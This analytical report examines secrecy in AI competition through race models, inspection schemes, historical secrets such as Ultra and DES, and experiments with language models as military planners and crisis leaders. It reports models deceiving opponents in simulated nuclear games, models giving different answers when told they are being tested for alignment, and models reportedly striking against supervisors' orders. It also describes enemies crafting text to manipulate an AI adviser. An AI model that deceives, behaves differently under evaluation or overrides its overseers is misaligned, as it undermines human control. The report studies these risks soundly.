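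In the model, a country follows an accelerating rival even when c is 30 because one reckless project already creates all the danger. If a second reckless project added to the danger, restraint could be more attractive.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information about the payoffs and risks, so the model does not cover a country that hides how close it is to AGI. But the payoffs still show how much trust restraint requires. If q is the probability that the rival is holding back, restraint is better when q is greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c. This threshold is 16/30, or 53%, when c is 30, and 10% when c is 160. Secrecy makes a race more likely if it lowers q below the threshold.

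In another version, the countries keep to their chosen speeds over many rounds, and p is the probability that AGI does not arrive in a given round. Mutual restraint is stable if

((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < r

where r is how much more a country earns per round from mutual restraint than from accelerating alone. With c at 10, the expression in square brackets is 6. If p is 0.9, r has to be more than 0.67, but if p is 0.5, r has to be more than 6. In this example, restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. If faster development also brings better products in the meantime, r is negative and this kind of restraint fails.

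The countries could also agree to hold back until one of them accelerates, and then both race permanently. When AGI seems distant, the threat of a permanent race can sustain restraint if going slowly together is better for each country in the meantime than racing. But this works only if each country can detect cheating, and a secret improvement in algorithms might go unnoticed even if satellites could spot every data center.

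Katzke and Futerman think the real situation is closer to the coordination game, which they call a trust dilemma. If AI were powerful enough to defeat a superpower, losing control of it would be a disaster for its owner too, so c would be large. But the same assumption makes A − B larger, so the trust required may not fall.

In one hypothetical example, racing looks rational. The US government thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it. If it regards losing control and a Chinese superintelligence as equally bad, it goes ahead. But if inspections convinced it that the chance of a Chinese project was only 5%, it would do better to wait.

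### Reassuring a rival

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it the power to do so. This is a severe form of Fearon's commitment problem, because the government might become strong enough to ignore the consequences of breaking its promise. The leaders who make the promise will also eventually be replaced, and power may change them while they are in office.

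States often show their sincerity by making a sacrifice, but this usually fails here. Suppose a peaceful government would gain 100 from developing AI without being attacked, while an aggressive one would gain 1,000 because it plans to dominate its rivals afterward. A sacrifice of 50 would not show which kind of government is making it, since both would be willing to. Only a penalty for attacking could separate the two, and in this example it would have to be more than 900 to make domination less attractive than peace. Damage to a country's reputation is unlikely to be that large.

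One speculative idea is for the United States to keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Patell and Guest admit that this is far outside normal security policy, and that a dominant state might take the chips back by force.

The United States could instead build AI that lacks the most threatening abilities or refuses to use them. For this to work, rivals would have to believe that the models they know about have these limits and that no others exist. Secrecy makes both claims hard to prove. A government that lets foreign experts examine a model may teach them how to build one, and proving that no hidden model exists could require tracking large numbers of chips across the country.

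Patell and Guest also suggest changing the special access programs that protect the most sensitive US weapons. The Pentagon can currently choose to tell only a few senior members and staff of congressional committees about some of these programs, and it could give up this option for weapons developed with AI. But announcing the change might suggest that such weapons were on the way.

They are more optimistic about rivals who doubt that AI can bring dominance or that the United States would abuse it. Such rivals may need only a little more confidence to decide against an attack.

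### Inspection that reveals little

Inspections could provide some of this confidence, but they can also expose things a state needs to hide. Katzke and Futerman draw on *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, a 2020 article by political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. It argues that inspectors must see enough to be sure a state is complying, but not so much that they endanger its security. If no form of inspection meets both conditions, the states may prefer an arms race.

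AI makes this trade-off difficult. Inspectors who toured the data center would learn how a model works and would also see the cooling and power systems, which Hendrycks and colleagues list among the targets for sabotage.

Katzke and Futerman accept that a treaty on all military AI would probably fail, because armies and civilians everywhere use similar systems. They are more hopeful about a ban on superintelligence projects, because nothing else would yet depend on those projects and they would need exceptionally large data centers. A state could also keep its training computers separate from those that run its military AI, so that inspectors would see less of the military systems. But companies also build very large data centers for commercial AI, so size alone may not identify a forbidden project.

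They also argue that inspections do not have to be perfect. With the payoffs in their example, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance (about 11%) that its rival is doing the same. The threshold in the RAND example with c at 30 was 53%, so how good inspections need to be depends heavily on how dangerous governments think a race would be.

Some methods reveal very little. Satellites show only what a rival can already see. Hendrycks and colleagues propose chips that report their own location. A chip can estimate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometers from the time signals take to reach it. That can show that the chip is in the right country without revealing what it is computing.

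Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest using AI as an inspector, though they call the idea speculative. The AI would read the code and commands inside a data center and report only whether the laboratory was following the rules. If it reported monthly, the rival would get just 12 yes-or-no answers a year, whereas a human inspector could remember and pass on much more. Both governments would have to trust the AI, though. The host might fear that it was secretly sending out more than its verdict, and the rival might fear that the host had tampered with it.

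An AI inspector also cannot check an undeclared data center, so it would have to work alongside satellites and chip tracking. A rival that knows a laboratory has trained only permitted models still doesn't know what those models have discovered, such as flaws in the rival's own software.

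## Historical cases of hidden and disclosed advantages

Governments exploited hidden flaws in their rivals' systems long before AI. The history of codebreaking, aircraft and submarines shows what governments gave up to keep such secrets and how the secrets came out.

### Ultra

During the Second World War, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park produced intelligence known as Ultra by reading German messages enciphered with the electromechanical Enigma machine and with more complex machines that the high command used. The Germans thought nobody could read their messages regularly because they had up to about fifty Enigma keys, or settings, in use at once and changed them daily. Hinsley (1993), who worked at Bletchley and later became the official historian of British wartime intelligence, recalls in *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* that Bletchley grew from about 120 staff in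 1939 to 7,000 in early 1944 and built machines the Germans had not imagined, including an early electronic computer.

In the four months to June 1941, German submarines sank 282,000 tons of shipping a month. Bletchley then broke the naval Enigma, the British steered convoys around the submarines, and losses fell to an average of 120,000 tons a month for the rest of the year. In a lecture, Hinsley (1992) cited an estimate that this saved about 350 ships.

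The advantage depended on secrecy because Germany could change its machines. In February 1942 its Atlantic submarines began using an Enigma with a fourth wheel, and Bletchley could not read their messages until December. Shipping losses rose sharply when the submarines returned to the North Atlantic convoy routes that autumn.

The Allies therefore restricted who could see Ultra and what they could do with it. The War Department's *Regulations for Maintaining the Security of Special Intelligence* (1944) governed American and British forces in the Pacific and Asia. Normally only the headquarters of an army or a larger formation received Ultra, and only a few senior officers there could read it. Orders to lower units could not give the exact time or place of an enemy operation, and nobody could mention Ultra in a war diary. Before attacking a target that Ultra had revealed, commanders had to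 send a reconnaissance aircraft or arrange some other explanation for the attack. If they couldn't, they could not attack, because under the regulations "momentary tactical advantage" did not justify any risk to the source.

A rough calculation shows why the rule was so strict. Suppose Ultra saved 160,000 tons of shipping a month, the war had 40 months left, and Bletchley could never recover the source once it was lost. Exposure would then mean losing another 6.4 million tons. A 1% risk of exposure would mean an expected loss of 64,000 tons, or about 15 ships, which is too much to risk for sinking one enemy freighter. In the last month of the war, the same risk would mean an expected loss of less than one ship.

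After the war, STANCICC (1946), a US committee on communications intelligence, recorded an objection to a similar rule. The objectors argued that officers often cannot know whether an advantage will be momentary, and that a small success may have large strategic effects. They wanted officers to weigh the gain against the risk.

The British put a lot of work into cover stories that hid their codebreaking. In some periods they sank up to 60% of the ships that supplied the German and Italian armies in North Africa. Before each attack, an aircraft or submarine had to sight the ship and report it by radio, so that the enemy would overhear. According to Hinsley, the Germans and Italians concluded that Britain had 400 submarines, when it had 25. To explain why a growing number of German submarines found fewer convoys in the Atlantic, the British spread a false story about radar that could detect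 a submerged submarine from hundreds of miles away. German officials investigated whether Enigma had been broken, but their cipher experts insisted that it was safe, so the officials blamed the radar.

Secrecy also limited what Britain told its allies. It sent the Soviet Union summaries of German plans, but pretended they came from German officers leaking through Switzerland. Churchill wanted to share more, but the officials in charge of Ultra resisted. They did not know that in 1943 a Soviet agent at Bletchley was passing decrypted messages to the Soviet embassy, so a country that soon became Britain's rival learned the secret that Britain had kept from Germany.

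Hinsley estimates that Ultra shortened the war in Europe by at least two years and probably four, though he rejects the claim that it won the war. His estimate depends on a long series of assumptions about how the war would have gone without Ultra, including that the Allies could not have landed in Normandy until 1946. Ultra was less useful when the Allies lacked the forces to act on it. In May 1941 the British knew the German plan for invading Crete in detail but still lost the island.

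The public learned of Ultra almost thirty years after the war. Until then, histories described its effects, such as the fall in shipping losses, without giving the cause. In *The Historical Impact of Revealing The Ultra Secret*, Deutsch writes that F. W. Winterbotham's 1974 book *The Ultra Secret* seemed to require historians to immediately revise their assumptions about the war's Atlantic sector.

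### Cryptographic discoveries that outsiders repeated

Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), Bletchley's successor, could not keep one of its discoveries to itself even though nobody stole it. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ showed that two people could in principle exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, a version of RSA, as it is now known.

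A toy example shows how RSA works. The recipient picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, keeps them secret, and publishes their product, 33, along with the exponent 3. To send the number 4, the sender calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient can use the two primes to work out that the exponent 7 reverses the process: 31⁷ divided by 33 leaves a remainder of 4. An eavesdropper would have to find the primes first, which is easy for 33 but was far beyond any computer of the time for numbers hundreds of digits long.

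Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the general idea in 1976, and three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found RSA in 1977. GCHQ was therefore about six years ahead on the idea and four on the method. It kept the discovery secret until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. As far as the public record shows, GCHQ made little practical use of it in the meantime, so secrecy brought the agency little advantage and denied its inventors the credit.

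A second cryptographic secret lasted longer. In the 1970s IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher for the US government's unclassified data. By 1974 its designers knew of an attack now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and compares the results. If some differences between the encrypted versions occur more often than they would by chance, the attacker can use them to learn about the key. IBM built DES to resist this attack. The National Security Agency (NSA) asked the company not to explain how, because other countries would have learned a powerful way to break ciphers from the explanation.

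Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, working in Israel, published the attack in 1990, about sixteen years after IBM had found it. Don Coppersmith, one of the DES designers, confirmed in 1994 that IBM had known about it. Secrecy also damaged trust in DES. Because nobody would explain the number tables inside it, some people suspected that the NSA had planted a backdoor, as they later did with the elliptic-curve seeds. The tables now look innocent too, but users had no way to know that at the time.

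The NSA also tried to slow academic research. In 1978 the US government imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device that George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, had tried to patent. It withdrew the order after protests. In 1981 a study group of academics and officials recommended, over Davida's dissent, that researchers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publishing them. Authors could ignore the agency's advice, and open research on cryptography kept growing. Even a compulsory American system would not have covered Biham and Shamir, who worked in Israel.

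### Weapons that the United States revealed or displayed

Some American military programs were public from the beginning, and Mahnken uses the B-1 bomber, among other cases, to show how openness can serve a strategy. The B-1 could fly low to evade Soviet radar, and American planners expected Moscow to respond by spending more on air defense, which already took about 15% of its military budget. That would leave less for offensive weapons. In 1987 Caspar Weinberger, the US defense secretary, told Congress that American bombers had already forced the Soviets to invest the equivalent of more than $120 billion in air defense. But he was defending his own budget, and the Soviet Union had spent heavily on air defense since 1945, so the B-1's share of that sum is unclear.

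The F-117 was a stealth aircraft, meaning it was very hard to detect on radar. It was only partly secret. *Aviation Week* reported on the research in June 1975, and Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced in August 1980 that the United States was developing stealth technology. But the Air Force hid the aircraft's design and the fact that it had entered service, and built a $200 million base in Nevada for it. The F-117 became operational in 1983, and the Pentagon unveiled it in November 1988.

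Secrecy kept the F-117 out of combat at least once, in 1986, when the Air Force nearly used it against Libya but Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger did not want to reveal it. The aircraft was still very effective when the United States used it extensively in the 1991 Gulf War, more than two years after its existence became public. Serbian forces shot one down in 1999, helped by luck and poor American planning, and reportedly gave pieces to Russia. The F-117's advantage therefore depended much less on secrecy than Ultra's did, at least against opponents weaker than the Soviet Union.

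American officials had reason to expect that the Soviet Union would be slow to counter stealth aircraft. Adolf Tolkachev, a Soviet radar engineer, spied for the United States from 1977 to 1985. A US intelligence estimate in 1985 concluded that Soviet air defenses would remain vulnerable to stealth aircraft for at least another decade. Without a source like Tolkachev, a government that reveals a weapon has to guess how quickly its rival can respond.

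The United States also used deception to protect stealth technology. Green and Long report that the CIA learned what Soviet spies were looking for and apparently fed them misleading information about how stealth worked. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting stealth aircraft. The Soviets knew that the technology existed, which may have helped deter them. But they may have made slow progress more because the problem was difficult than because they were deceived.

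For the B-2, a larger stealth bomber, the Air Force put security ahead of performance, schedule and price. Secrecy added perhaps 10–15% to the bomber's cost, yet an engineer at a supplier still sold information about its radar to the Soviets. Members of Congress also worried that the Pentagon was using secrecy to avoid scrutiny, and in 1986 the Air Force published the program's total cost.

Secrecy can do more harm by limiting practice, the problem Holmes raised. France developed an early machine gun, the mitrailleuse, so secretly in the 1860s that its army had little chance to learn how to use it. The weapon made hardly any difference in the war with Prussia that followed.

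Domestic politics also influenced what the United States revealed. Brown made his announcement during an election campaign, partly to answer criticism of President Carter for canceling the B-1. The Reagan administration, which had accused Carter of playing politics with stealth, waited until just after the 1988 election to unveil the F-117. A rival would have misread both disclosures if it had treated them as calculated signals.

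In one case the United States displayed a capability it did not have. The Homing Overlay Experiment of 1983 and 1984 tested whether an interceptor could hit an incoming missile warhead in flight. The test's directors planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close, so that the Soviets would think it had hit. The first three interceptors missed by too much for the deception to work. For the fourth test, the directors removed the explosives but lit up the target to make it easier to find, and the interceptor hit it. The deception was partly meant to make Moscow spend money on missile defenses and on ways to defeat American ones.

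The Pentagon stopped the deception because it was hard to manage and because exposure would have damaged America's reputation for technology. In 1993 *The New York Times* reported that the rigged test had fooled Congress as well as the Kremlin. Mahnken quotes a Soviet ambassador who recalled that his leaders took Reagan's missile defense plans seriously, but this is weak evidence that the deception worked, because Reagan had announced those plans more than a year before the successful test.

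### Green and Long's Cold War cases

Green and Long's main case is the American hunt for Soviet missile submarines, which Polmar and Moore call the greatest naval threat to the United States in the Cold War. In the 1960s, the United States could track many of these submarines, and their movements gave it unusually good warning of a major war. It kept its tracking ability secret because it expected the Soviets to fix the problem if they found out.

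The Soviets found out from John Walker, an American sailor who sold them secrets. Long says in International Security's podcast that they then built missiles with a much longer range, so their submarines could stay near home under the protection of other Soviet forces. The United States needed years to recover part of what it had lost.

By the 1980s American admirals were discussing submarine hunting openly in Congress. They believed that the Soviets would struggle to build quieter submarines, and a former official told Green and Long that the aim was to show Moscow that the American lead was too large to overcome. Long considers this approach fairly effective. But a history published by the Naval War College calls 1980 to 1990 a period of "acoustic parity", which suggests that the Soviets narrowed the gap more than the Americans had expected.

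Green and Long contrast two smaller cases from the same decade. According to East German intelligence, the United States had an electronic warfare program called CANOPY WING that could disrupt Soviet command of nuclear forces. The United States kept the program secret because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily. But after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted radio conversations to prove that Moscow was lying. The United States had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defense forces were likely to resist changing their procedures, which would have been expensive. Both choices fit the theory, although CANOPY WING is known mainly through Eastern Bloc spies.

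### How far the cases apply to AI

These secrets ended in different ways, and tighter security would have helped with only some of them.

| Secret | How long it lasted | What ended it | Would tighter security have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra | Throughout the war against Germany; until 1974 for the public | A book by a former officer | Not needed against Germany |
| Public-key cryptography | About 6 years | Independent discovery | No |
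| Differential cryptanalysis | About 16 years | Independent discovery | No |
| Submarine tracking | Several years | A spy | Yes |
| F-117 in service | 5 years | The owner's decision | Not needed |

The lengths in the table are probably shorter than is typical, because the best-kept secrets are missing from the record. If four secrets last 10, 20, 30 and 80 years, a historian looking back after 50 years finds only the first three and calculates an average of 20 years, while the average of all four is 35.

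AI differs from most of these cases in that one system can make many kinds of discoveries. The F-117 was useful for one job, and Bletchley's machines broke particular ciphers. A general-purpose model might find both software flaws and new sensor materials. A state that loses one of these secrets still has the system that found it. But if the model is on sale, a rival state can use it to look for the same things, whereas Germany had no access to Britain's codebreaking machines.

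Private companies also build the leading models, which makes wartime rules hard to apply. The War Department could tell officers what to write in their diaries and which postings to avoid, but a company's researchers can resign and join a competitor. E. J. Herold, a former NATO official and IBM executive, says in the International Security podcast that commercial technology firms are not naturally secretive but learn secrecy quickly when a government customer needs it. He adds that some have refused to work for governments at all. The NSA's dealings with IBM and with academics also suggest that companies can learn secrecy, since IBM kept quiet for about twenty years while the academics continued to publish.

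The greatest difference is how many groups are working on the same problems. Suppose a discovery takes a laboratory four years on average, with an equal chance of success each month. If a state has one rival laboratory, its lead lasts about four years on average. If it has five independent rivals, the first of them makes the discovery after about ten months. In practice the laboratories read the same papers and hire each other's staff, so they may all miss something, or all find it within weeks, as happened with the weaknesses in cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI each found separately in 2026.

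People who want a government AI program often compare it to the Manhattan Project, the secret American effort to build the atomic bomb. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" program to develop AGI. The comparison makes secrecy look more effective than it is likely to be for AI. The Soviet Union, with help from spies, tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. Much of that delay came from producing plutonium, which took time even for a country that knew the design. The secrecy was also noticeable from outside. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb.

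Training a frontier model is somewhat like making plutonium, because it takes scarce inputs (in this case chips) and large industrial sites. Using what the model discovers can be much easier. A rival that learns of a flaw in a cipher may need only a few pages of mathematics and an ordinary computer to exploit it. For discoveries of this kind, public-key cryptography is a better precedent than the atomic bomb. GCHQ lost its lead in public-key cryptography without a leak, because outside researchers found the same methods independently.

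Independent discovery does not always end a secret, however. GCHQ lost its exclusive knowledge of public-key cryptography because Diffie and Hellman published their work. If the second laboratory to find a flaw is in the same country and also keeps quiet, the state can keep its advantage over foreign rivals.

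## Experiments on AI in command decisions and crises

The secrets in these historical cases were things a state knew or could build. If commanders take advice from AI, how the AI makes its choices also becomes worth hiding, because a rival who understands this can plan around it. There is no close historical precedent, so the evidence comes from experiments in which AI plans air operations or plays a national leader in an invented crisis.

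### Planning air operations

Since 2025 the US Air Force has run experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) in Las Vegas. Software teams, most of them from private companies, get about two weeks to build an AI tool for one part of managing an air battle. The Air Force then compares the tools with military crews working on similar problems.

In the third experiment, in September 2025, American, Canadian and British crews and AI tools from seven software teams proposed courses of action for problems such as planning an airstrike or protecting a disabled ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account, that the crews took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were valid.

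In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the program, explained why the comparison favors the AI tools. Most of the crews had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. The organizers deliberately put the crews under stress. The crews and the AI tools received the same 20 or so pages of briefing, which the crews often forgot under pressure. The company with the best tool had reworked all the spreadsheets and text so that its software could read them.

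The Air Force also compared the best of several tools with the crews as a whole. If each of the seven tools had an 80% chance of producing a valid plan and submitted 30 plans, the best of them would score about 89% on average by luck. Luck can explain part of the 97%, but not a gap of 49 percentage points.

The AI's results had been less favorable in the second experiment, in July 2025. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), a general on the program said that people made three plans in about 16 minutes while AI made ten in eight seconds, but that some of the AI's plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. The third experiment was not a good test of whether developers had fixed such errors, because its simulation could not fully represent weather and staff had to announce closed airfields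 and delays by hand.

| Experiment | What the AI did | Speed | Valid plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, 2025 | Suggested actions against a target | About 7 times as fast as people | No more mistakes than people |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Matched weapons to targets | 10 plans in 8 seconds; people made 3 in 16 minutes | About as accurate as people |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Proposed full courses of action | Under 1 minute; people took about 19 | Best tool 97%, people 48% |
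| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | 5 or 6 tasks in the time people needed for 1 | No figure given |
| DASH, July 2026 | Recommended actions and plans for ambiguous problems | No figure given | No figure given |

The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* is the source of the claim that the second experiment's software was as accurate as people. The claim is compatible with the general's remarks, since people make invalid plans too. The Air Force itself decided which plans were valid, and its public accounts don't name the judges or explain how they scored the plans.

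MASH, the successor in May 2026, linked tools from different companies so that each tool's output became the next one's input. The speed in the table is one captain's estimate. According to Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, the airmen and Space Force members who used the tools also evaluated them, with the developers sitting directly behind them. Ohlund told DefenseScoop in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that analysts were still working on the data.

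Small errors can add up when tools are linked. The Air Force counts 13 steps in making a plan that a force can carry out, and proposing courses of action is only one of them. If AI got each step right 97% of the time, with independent errors that nobody caught, 67% of finished plans would be free of mistakes. Ohlund said none of the tools in the third experiment was ready for planning staffs to use.

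### Simulated nuclear crises

A leader in a crisis has to guess what an opponent wants and has no answer to check the guess against, whereas an air battle plan can be checked against the aircraft's fuel limits. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played once against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns.

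In every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal of what it intended to do and a private action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time. Their options formed a ladder of 30 steps from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored the steps from −95 to 1,000 but did not show the models the scores. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only that side knew about the accident.

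At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war was rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, each time because an accident escalated a lesser nuclear action. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved concessions, even when it was losing. Opponents reduced their level of force after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks.

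| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Average error in predicting the opponent, in points | 85 | 97 | 149 |

The models also deceived each other. Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had signaled in 72–75% of turns, and Gemini in only half. Claude matched its signals 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but in the middle of the escalation ladder it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. Its opponents failed to adapt, although they could see its earlier moves.

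The models' predictions were good on average, since an error of 85 points is small compared with the 275 points between nuclear posturing and tactical nuclear use. But some of the worst errors came at the most important moments. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and often did less than it had signaled. Gemini concluded that GPT-5.2 was bluffing and predicted a conventional attack. On the next turn, GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign, which an accident then turned into all-out war.

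GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. If deadlines had no effect, its six losses would include all four games without a deadline only about 3% of the time. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have caused part of the difference.

The instructions also encouraged some of this behavior. Payne told the models that one of the two leaders was unpredictable and, in some scenarios, that an opportunity might not come again. Gemini's statements about using its reputation for unpredictability may therefore come as much from its assigned role as from its training. The opponents were other models, so the 25% figure doesn't show how a human government would respond to a nuclear threat. Payne also points out that fear restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis, whereas a model has nothing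 to fear from a simulated war.

### What later models changed

Two studies from 2024 had already raised concerns about escalation. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight countries over 14 turns, with one model playing all eight. Each country chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear strikes. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in simulations that began in peace, after an invasion or after a cyberattack. All five escalated in some form, sometimes suddenly and for no clear reason. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

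*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts, who formed 48 teams and advised the US president in an imaginary crisis with China near Taiwan. The models then simulated similar teams in the same crisis. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. All three were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let a new AI weapon select targets. The models were poor at imitating individuals, and their choices did not differ significantly when the instructions described the team members as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths.

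*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 later models. Some of the models launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and those that reasoned better were no safer.

The largest of these studies gives a calmer impression. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to choose among fixed options in 151 scenarios written by experts. They varied the wording and the country the model was advising, and asked every question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. The models made nuclear threats much more often, 8–22% of the time depending on the model.

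Models used nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers in one study and in 95% of games in another, partly because a game contains many decisions. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players made about 31 choices. If each choice had a 2% chance of being nuclear use, 47% of games would include it. The rest of the difference probably comes from facing an opponent who also escalates, and from the different models and instructions. Testing a model with single questions may therefore make it look safer than it would be in a long crisis.

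Payne had no human players for comparison, and neither did Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, so their results don't show whether a human staff in the same position would have made fewer nuclear threats.

### How much the wording matters

Adding one sentence to a prompt can make a model give very different advice. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. He described each war by its chance of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost, setting each to high or low. Each model judged all 32 combinations ten times. He then repeated the experiment with an opening sentence that told the model it was being tested for alignment with human values.

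The extra sentence reduced average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, and willingness fell in all 20 models. The chance of success had the greatest influence on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian deaths had the greatest influence on 12 of the 20 when it was included. This happened mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support, not because they all gave more weight to civilian deaths.

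Language can have a similar effect. In Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), a model advises a nuclear-armed country that is already winning against a rival that cannot retaliate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched nuclear weapons in 40% of English runs and no Japanese runs. When Touchent told it to do all its reasoning in English, launches rose to 93%. When he kept the English prompt but told it to reason in Japanese, they fell to 37%. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language.

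Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because some models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. He also told the models that their leaders expected them to win, and launching guaranteed a win. His launch rates are therefore weak evidence of what a model would advise in a real war. The changes in those rates between conditions are more informative, since the strategic situation stayed the same.

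The models in Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues' study often gave different answers to the same question, even when the wording did not change. All five answers to a question about escalation were the same only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some runs and neither in others. A commander who asked once would not know whether the answer was typical.

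### Prediction and judgment

In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue that AI makes people more important in war. They divide a decision into four parts: data about the situation, a prediction of what will happen, a judgment about which outcome is best, and the action itself. AI makes prediction easier, so armies use more of it, which raises the value of the good data and clear judgment that prediction needs.

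Suppose a commander has two plans for reopening a strait. One has a 90% chance of success and would kill 500 civilians, and the other has a 70% chance and would kill 50. Better AI can make these four numbers more accurate, but it can't settle whether a 20-point higher chance of success is worth 450 more civilian deaths, because that depends on what the commander's country values.

The air force experiments support the part of the argument about data, since the most successful tool belonged to the company that had put the most work into preparing its data. They also show how human attention can become scarce when tools produce predictions with little effort. In the second DASH experiment, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An officer would need more than 100 hours to check one tool's solutions at one minute each.

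The experts in DASH-3 produced valid plans only 48% of the time, mainly, by Ohlund's account, because they forgot or misremembered unfamiliar information. This weakness in handling data may count against relying more on people, but it doesn't show that the experts were confused about what they wanted to achieve. The Air Force has since moved closer to testing judgment. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Ohlund describes the latest problems as ones in which people must weigh trade-offs and "there is no perfect answer". Such problems also make it harder to calculate what share of plans are valid.

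A more serious objection is that today's models also propose plans and choose between them, so an army could leave the judgment to AI. Chupilkin's results are a good reason not to, because a model whose priorities change with one sentence isn't applying its country's values consistently. The results also support stating those values explicitly and checking that the model follows them. They don't prove that a tired general would be more consistent, and none of these experiments repeatedly tested people and models on the same question in the same way.

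### Why hide which model advises a commander

A rival that can run the same model can rehearse a crisis. It could describe each move it is considering, ask the model a hundred times how to respond, and pick the move for which the model most often recommends a weak response. It could also find out how many decisions ahead the model plans. None of these researchers tested this, but their results suggest it could work.

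In Payne's games, opponents learned from GPT-5.2's restraint that they could pressure it, and it lost every game without a deadline. In games with a deadline, opponents who expected the same restraint sometimes lost to a sudden nuclear escalation. A rival that had tested GPT-5.2 beforehand with a deadline in the instructions might have predicted this change. Access to a model can therefore reveal behavior that years of observing the government that uses it would not.

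A state gains more from hiding which model it uses when the models it might be using differ more. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues compared all 28 pairs of their eight models. Patterns of answers differed significantly in 27 pairs on questions about escalation, but in none on questions about whether to build nuclear weapons, so on those questions a rival would not need to know which model its opponent used. Even on escalation, a rival could run all eight models and prepare for the answers they share.

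Reliability also conflicts with secrecy. Gemini gave the same answer all five times to 72% of the escalation questions, while DeepSeek did so for 25%. A commander would usually prefer the more consistent adviser, but a rival can predict it more easily. The commander could avoid this problem by asking the model for several good plans and choosing among them at random, as Fearon's general does with his coin.

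An enemy that can manipulate an AI adviser is potentially more dangerous than one that can only predict its advice. The adviser reads intercepted messages, news reports and the enemy's public statements, and the enemy writes some of these. If the enemy knows which model the adviser uses, it can privately test thousands of phrasings and use the one that makes the model most cautious. Goldfarb and Lindsay expected rivals to target data and judgment for this sort of reason. However, Chupilkin put his sentence at the beginning of the model's instructions. It might have much less effect in the middle of a long intelligence report, and a careful army would filter what its model reads.

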